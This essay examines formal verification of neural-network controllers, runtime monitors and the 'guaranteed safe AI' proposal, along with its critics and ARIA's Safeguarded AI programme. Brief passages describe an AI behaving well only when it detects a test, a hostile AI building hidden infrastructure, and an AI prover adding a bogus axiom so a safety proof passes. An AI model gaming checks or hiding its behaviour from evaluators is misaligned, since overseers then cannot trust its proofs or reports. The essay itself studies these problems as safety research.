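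A coverage of 99.68% per image is less reassuring over a sequence of images. If the errors in 20 images were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within the bounds would be 0.9968²⁰, or about 94%. Errors in successive images are usually related, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The guarantee no longer holds after an error outside the bounds, though such an error doesn't by itself take the aircraft off the runway.

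Random testing is a poor substitute for worst-case analysis. In a second example, Lin and colleagues studied a rover that navigates between obstacles by camera in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres a second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. They simulated 10,000 runs with random sensing errors from each starting state on a grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states that their analysis found, because random errors seldom push in the same harmful direction for long. From the analysis, they calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and built a rule that switches on the lights before that time runs out.

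### A second network in place of the camera

When a controller relies on a camera, we would like to prove that every image the camera can produce in a given state leads to a safe action. But *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that there is no known way to describe mathematically which real images are possible from that state.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator G, a network that takes a state s and two extra numbers z and returns an image. The extra numbers stand for whatever differs between two images from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining G to the controller C gives a single network from states to actions. The safety condition becomes

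∀s ∀z (Inv(s) ∧ Range(z) → Inv(step(s, C(G(s, z))))),

where Range limits the extra numbers. The images have only 8 by 16 pixels, but that still makes 128 inputs, whereas the combined network has four.

They trained the generator on 10,000 images of a runway from a flight simulator and divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that if the aircraft starts with a heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it is close to the centre after 16 seconds.

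The proof covers the images that G can produce. Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one to see how well the generated images substitute for real ones. Exact matches are unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover even the training images. One could close this gap by also proving that small changes to a generated image are harmless, but they left this for later. All the training images came from the same 200 metres of one runway, so the distances provide no information about rain or dusk.

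Verification of such combined networks has since improved a great deal. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used a benchmark in which a car with a camera must brake before an obstacle. The previous best method had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds undecided. The new method decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464, and took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. However, the generator in this benchmark reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure, so the results apply to a car whose camera takes very poor pictures.

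For the colour version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. The new generator is far more accurate than the original and has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. Their method has decided over 80% of the cells so far. They had to replace the benchmark's image-processing network with a simpler one because the original takes much more computation to verify. They trained and tested the generator on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

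*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that the camera affects the vehicle only through the controller, so a generated image need not match the real one exactly if the controller responds to both in the same way. Any difference in response is an error in the action, which a first-order sentence can allow for. If the approach controller used camera images to estimate distance, for instance, it would be enough that no real image made the estimate more than 2 metres too long. But that is again a claim about every real image, and tests can support it only for images already taken.

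### Monitors for the plant

Only measurement can show whether the wheels grip and the obstacle stays where it is. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a proof about a model implies the safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore tests the model during operation, using the kind of monitor formula that VerSAILLE applies before deployment.

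A runtime monitor has to check a stricter condition than the safety property itself, one that also guarantees future safety. A monitor for d > 0 would raise the alarm only at the moment of collision, too late to prevent it. A computer can stop a program that violates a property and report an error, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a physical system can't go back in time and try something else.

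For the approach controller there are two such conditions. The first is the control envelope from earlier. Before the vehicle carries out a movement m, a control monitor checks that

0 ≤ m ∧ m ≤ d − 2.

If the condition fails, the computer discards the command and uses a fallback, here "stand still". Mitsch and Platzer prove that this replacement keeps the system within its invariant as long as the plant behaves as the model describes. The monitor catches bad commands, such as the overshoot from 140 metres, whether they come from poor training, rounding or an input outside the checked range. The formula is also far shorter than the network, so its rounding errors are much easier to account for.

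The second condition is the earlier plant axiom, applied to measurements. After the movement, a model monitor compares the new distance d⁺ with the old one:

d − m ≤ d⁺ ∧ d⁺ ≤ d.

If this fails, the vehicle has moved too far, rolled back or met a moving obstacle. The movement has already happened, so the damage may be done. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for this case guarantees recovery only if the fallback could have intervened when the violation began. The table shows what the two monitors can do for the approach controller when its fallback is to stand still.

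| What goes wrong | When the monitor raises an alarm | Does standing still prevent contact? |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle starts at 140 metres | before the first movement | yes |
| from 100 metres, it moves 1.5 times the command, then 2.5 times | after the first step, at 26.5 metres instead of 51 | yes |
| from 20 metres, it moves 2.5 times the command | at the collision | no |
| obstacle approaches 1 cm per step | after the first step | no, the vehicle has to back away |
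| sensor reads 3 metres too far | never | no alarm |

The constant error in the last row is the most worrying because it shifts the old and new readings by the same amount. If the true distance starts at 2 metres, the readings go from 5 to 3.5 metres, exactly as the model predicts for a command of 1.5. Another sensor that measures the distance in a different way could reveal the error.

The fourth row assumes a perfect sensor. If each reading can be off by 5 centimetres, two readings of an unchanged distance can differ by 10, and the monitor must accept such a difference to avoid constant false alarms. An obstacle that creeps forward by 1 centimetre per step then passes every comparison of successive readings. The monitor can detect it by comparing readings that are further apart. If the vehicle is standing still 1.9 metres from the obstacle, the obstacle has moved 21 centimetres after 21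 steps. Even with the largest permitted errors, the first and last readings then differ by at least 11 centimetres, so the monitor detects the movement while the vehicle still has 1.69 metres in which to react. Mitsch and Platzer extend the theory to such cases, where the monitor has to draw conclusions about a quantity it can't measure exactly from how other measurements change over time.

Other people and vehicles are part of the plant too. In Mitsch and Platzer's running example, an aircraft avoids an intruder on the assumption that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. If the intruder turns, the measured positions no longer fit the model and the proof no longer applies. The fallback then needs its own proof of safety for an intruder that turns.

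The monitor is itself a program with its own arithmetic. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend a safety proof down to the executable controller and its monitors, and tested the result on ordinary robotics hardware. The main remaining assumption about the vehicle is that its physical environment behaves as the model describes, which the monitors check at runtime.

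### Checking a certificate on the way

Sometimes engineers don't have time to verify a barrier certificate for every state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do part of the verification while the system runs. At every step, their monitor calculates a region that contains all the states the system could reach in the next few seconds. It then checks the certificate's conditions in the part of this region that matters for safety and triggers a fail-safe if a condition fails. The monitor needs limits on what the controller can command, but no access to the controller.

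The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. For one certificate, a network with 8 layers of 16 units, an existing verifier had reached no answer after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. Another test used a 16-layer certificate that was known to be wrong. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 runs when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A wrong certificate can thus be good enough for the states that a particular run visits. A longer lookahead finds more faults, but some are in states the satellite would never have reached.

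Henzinger and colleagues predict the reachable states from a model, so any mistake in the model's physics carries over to the monitor. ModelPlex checks for that kind of mistake, so the two methods complement each other. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that when a system is already close to leaving its safe set, the fail-safe may activate too late.

### How often will the model fail?

Before deployment, engineers also want to know how many alarms to expect. Suppose they record n steps of the approach vehicle, and in every step it moves between 0 and 2 times the commanded distance, the range for which the invariant holds. If a share p of all steps fell outside this range, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent steps would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 steps without a violation, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3%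 of steps violate the assumption. The probability of a violation during a 20-step approach is then at most 6%. To lower the per-step bound to one in a million, they would have to record about 3 million steps without a violation.

The same kind of calculation applies when failures do occur. Sangeerth and colleagues' robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, so they can estimate the true collision rate from that starting point at roughly 3% to 6%.

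A statistical bound from testing applies only if the steps on the road are like the steps in the test. A thousand steps on dry asphalt are no evidence about ice. The bound needs no model of the wheels, whereas a proof depends on the model but covers every case in its range.

### The operating range

Car and aircraft engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system has to handle. For the approach controller, we can enforce part of it with a small change. If the program replaces every reading above 100 metres with 100, the vehicle moves 49 metres from anywhere beyond that distance, and

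∀d (0 ≤ d → d − F(min(d, 100)) ≥ 0)

is true without an upper bound. The condition that the vehicle must start within 100 metres has disappeared from the sentence, because the program now takes care of it.

Regulators ask for more than limits on single inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in the second issue of its machine learning guidance (2024), expects applicants to define the parameters of the operational design domain and their ranges. Applicants must also show that their data are complete and representative of that domain, and the system should monitor whether its inputs fall within it. A proof over the full range of distances and speeds could establish coverage for those two parameters. For light, weather or worn runway markings, engineers would first need to describe the conditions in terms of what the sensors measure.

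When a vehicle leaves the range of conditions it was checked for, it needs a safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for the pilot, but one in flight needs either a second controller that works in the new conditions or enough warning for a person to take over. For camera images, developers can train a detector to flag images unlike the training data. But as with the learned pedestrian detectors, no verifier can prove that it catches every unfamiliar scene.

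## Whether the method can support claims about AI in the open world

When a controller steers an aircraft or chooses a dose of medicine, a few equations describe what happens next. Nobody has such equations for an AI system that writes software, gives advice or talks to millions of people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes much the same method for AI in general, including future systems more intelligent than humans.

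Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Tests also can't rule out that a system behaves well only because it has detected the test. The researchers compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

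The proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the approach controller, the world model is the rule that the next distance is d − F(d), the specification is that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle, and the verifier is the program that searches for a counterexample. In Tarski's terms, the world model and the AI system together form the structure, the specification is the sentence, and the verifier checks whether the structure satisfies the sentence.

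### Many models instead of one

Truth in one structure is the simplest case. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of world models, and the verifier then has to establish the specification for every member of the set. They suggest this approach for modelling people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. The model includes everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities. In first-order logic, the relation Next can represent these possibilities because it allowed several successors for one state.

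A world model can also be a probability distribution over several candidate models. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the approach vehicle moves exactly as far as the controller commands, and think there is a 9% chance that it moves 1.5 times as far and a 1% chance that it moves 2.5 times as far. A vehicle that starts 100 metres away is safe in the first two cases and hits the obstacle in the third, so the probability of a collision is 1%. But this figure covers only the cases the engineers thought of. If there is also a 5% chance that the obstacle creeps forward, which eventually causes a collision at any speed, the true probability is nearly 6%.

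Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a policy is safe in reality when the world model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Calculating it requires a value for ε, which the proof can't supply.

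They also rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 4, it comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Normally, only sentences about a system's outputs can reach that level, and such sentences can't rule out a collision, as we saw in the example of the overshooting vehicle.

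### Can anyone write the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other risks.

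The AI threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so it doesn't have to be exact as long as what really happens is among the possibilities it allows. This is a good answer to the demand for precision. For example, the proof that the approach controller was safe covered every movement between 0 and twice the command, and it required no knowledge of tyres. But allowing more possibilities again makes the specification harder to meet. If a model allows everything people might do after reading a chatbot's reply, it allows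 harm after almost any reply, and no useful chatbot could meet the specification.

Their second answer is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. I find this less convincing than it looks, because a planner needs only one course of action that works and can choose one whose effects are easy to predict, while a safety proof has to cover every course of action the system might take. The planner's model may also be encoded in a network that no human can audit.

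Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong, the point Dickson disputes.

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied under Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. One commenter objected that nobody could predict from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under high pressure, without having observed it. Another agreed with Omohundro on the physics but acknowledged that direct simulations from the theory of quarks can handle about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. In logical terms, the axioms of physics might entail a safety sentence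 without anyone being able to find the proof. Engineers therefore rely on measured regularities, such as how well rubber grips asphalt.

Omohundro's stronger reply is that we don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design new ones to be provably safe. This works well for software, and a commenter who called the larger proposals "wildly unrealistic" agreed that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter also asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A first-order sentence stating this would have to quantify over all the other systems on the internet, so the structure would have to contain them.

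Omohundro then explained that his aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. For example, engineers would prove that no attacker of a specified kind can extract a cryptographic key. Such a proof needs a model of the lock and of the attacker's possible moves, but not of the attacker's mind. It does not cover what an AI system does elsewhere. When another commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

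Dickson's objection therefore holds for open-ended effects on people and societies, but not for systems that engineers design with a proof in mind.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on random inputs, and he says he likes formal verification as one method among several.

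His first objection is that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verifiers. He is right about proofs covering the whole network, but the proposal doesn't depend on one. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a guarantee about each output, even if the system that produced it is opaque. The control monitor for the approach vehicle works this way, since it checks the movement rather than the network. He also says that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers is completely irrelevant. That is too strong, because a sufficient margin can cover the rounding.

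Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that the proposal hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time listing possible threats and asking whether each is a real concern. The published answer is again that a world model makes assumptions explicit. A list of threats also depends on beliefs about the world, and it's easier to leave one out of a list without noticing.

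Replacing one difficult question with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier to answer. For the approach vehicle, the proof replaced a question about all future collisions with one about single movements, which engineers can measure.

DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably make only safe DNA, which Hatfield-Dodds likened to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later said they meant a list of approved sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. It is realistic to aim to verify that a machine makes only the sequences on that list. Biologists would still have to judge whether those sequences are harmless, but they can do so before anyone uses the machine.

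The objection stands for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because no such simpler question is known. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

A powerful AI system also makes any remaining error in the model more dangerous. Gusts of wind occur regardless of which ones the engineers modelled, but an AI system that optimises for a goal may find exactly the actions whose harm the specification fails to capture. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

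### Field, Smith and Fetzer

These arguments have a long history in philosophy and computer science, and Hartry Field discussed the part that concerns language in "Tarski's Theory of Truth" (1972). Tarski had explained the truth of sentences in terms of what their basic words refer to. Field argued that Tarski explained reference itself only by listing which object each name stands for and which objects each predicate applies to. He compared this to listing the valence of each chemical element, which determines how it combines with others. Such a list can be correct without explaining what valence is. Chemists wanted to know which properties of atoms give them their valences, and Field wanted a similar account of what connects words to things.

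The three-state machine had the same gap. Its structure assigned the set {c} to Unsafe, but the definition of truth didn't explain why c belonged there. Field hoped to fill this gap with causal theories of reference, which trace a word's connection to an object through the history of its use. The number d in the approach controller has a similar causal connection. A reading of 10 stands for ten metres because the sensor produces it when the obstacle is about ten metres away. Engineers can test this with a tape measure, but they have no comparable instrument for testing what "harm" refers to.

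Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar point about computers in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He argued that programmers first build a model of the problem and then write the program in terms of that model. A correctness proof relates the program to the model, but no such proof covers the relation between the model and the world. Smith's opening example is from 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification might not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers could have left the moon out of the specification too.

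The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the same argument more recently in a column that egdaylight quotes. She writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

In *Program verification* (1988), James Fetzer claimed that completely reliable verification of programs is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, whereas a running program is a physical cause.

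In *Fetzer*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2019) gives a counterexample to the blanket claim that no program running on real hardware can be proved to meet a specification. He considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, and the proof takes a single step. But such a specification permits everything, so the example doesn't help anyone who wants to rule out a collision.

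Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, gives a more practical answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He notes that people who verify a security architecture usually assume that its encryption is unbreakable. Every such assumption has to be addressed somehow, he writes, but not necessarily by formal verification. On this view, we prove a conditional about a running program: if the chip computes F and the wheels turn as described, the vehicle doesn't hit the obstacle. Fetzer is right that no deduction can establish the "if" part, but the conditional is still worth proving, just as engineers' calculations about bridges are worth doing even though they also rest on assumptions.

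Smith's conclusion holds up better than Fetzer's. It also applies fully to guaranteed safe AI, because the verifier in that scheme compares an AI system with a world model, not with the world itself.

### What was verified in a robot with a large policy

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine a large policy with a formal guarantee. It divides a robot's policy in two so that the large part does not have to be verified. A foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data, receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 units receives these numbers, along with readings from separate safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and determines the action.

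Corsi and colleagues verified only the safety module S. A typical requirement is that the robot must not drive forward when something is close ahead:

∀s ∀z (Close(s) ∧ −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 → S(s, z) ≠ forward)

The variable s stands for the laser readings and z for the foundation model's numbers. Because z ranges over all permitted values, the sentence covers anything the foundation model might produce, including numbers that are completely wrong about the scene. This applies the earlier technique of quantifying over what is unknown to a whole network.

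The verifier searched for regions of inputs in which the module meets the requirements, rather than proving such sentences for all inputs. A runtime shield monitors the module on the remaining inputs and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Runs with a violation, without and with shield | Successful runs, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 2D playground | 99.4% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
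| Simulated indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% and 0% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Simulated indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Simulated outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% and 0% | 89.6% and 87.2% |
| Physical indoor robot | 77.1% | 27.8% and 0% | 61.1% and 61.1% |

Even in the certified regions, the result is weaker than a true universal sentence. The verifier relies on random sampling, and in the simulations its target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. Violations can occur much more than 0.5% of the time if the robot often encounters the unsafe inputs, and the bound that Corsi and colleagues prove grows accordingly.

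These are open-loop properties, so the proof assumes that the robot stops when told to and that the lasers are properly calibrated. The physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, which is encouraging compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. But at 95% confidence, 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15% per run.

The method also works only for dangers that the safety sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. To follow that rule, the robot has to recognise the cup in camera images. It relies on the foundation model for this, and nobody has verified that model.

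There is less to report on language models that act as agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover only one step or a few. It also describes an experiment in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to agents completing tasks safely. The abstract of a June 2026 PLDI keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), is more optimistic. It announces methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. The guarantees it describes are stronger than those from benchmarks or red teaming, but weaker than a proof about every conversation.

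### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

The largest test of the guaranteed safe AI idea is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use frontier AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

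In November 2025 the programme abandoned a planned effort to train specialised AI systems for the work. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so models would probably gain the necessary skills without the programme's help. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the training effort to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

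Nora Ammann, the new director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Power grids, medical devices and supply chains remain possible later applications. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, funding for cybersecurity projects is available on a rolling basis, and several of the theory projects have closed while others continue, including one on a "quantitative predicate logic" for verified machine learning.

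The official reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so it would be unfair to call it an admission that the critics were right about world models. Still, the programme has moved to the field where world models are easiest to write. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, whose surroundings consist largely of data packets with a known format. An earlier American military programme is a good precedent. Ammann recalls that its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Quantitative guarantees for AI that acts in the physical world are harder to achieve, and there has not yet been a comparable demonstration of them.

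### What AI makes cheaper

Dickson doubted that AI would help much with modelling before superintelligence, but he expected it to help with proofs, and it has. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person and a group of AI agents built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could repeat this. But machine-checked proofs plausibly save time when AI writes code faster than people can review it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise expects coding agents to make verification practical for much more infrastructure, but warns that verification can't remove all risks.

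AI suits the task of proving safety sentences because a small program can check its proofs, as with the certificates that verifiers produce, so nobody has to trust the AI. Better provers can also find invariants and certificates that people would miss, so more true safety sentences will become provable in practice, although the worst-case limits on verification remain.

The checking program doesn't judge the premises. Suppose we ask an AI system to prove the approach vehicle safe, and it adds the axiom

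∀d (2 ≤ d → 2 ≤ step(d)).

The safety proof is now a few lines long and valid, but it would be just as valid for a vehicle with no brakes. An AI system can produce such a proof without malice, just by searching for axioms that make the proof succeed.

Specifications can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, which risks false assurance. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search improves. The programme is funding tools that help people examine them, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions.

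AI makes models easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues describe language models that write world models as readable programs, which experts can inspect and compare with data. An AI system can also propose rival models, such as one in which the obstacle moves, and work out which measurement would distinguish them. This shortens the search for a good model, but confirming the model still takes observations. These can be collected quickly for a vehicle in a yard, but they don't exist yet for an AI system's effects on a society over ten years.
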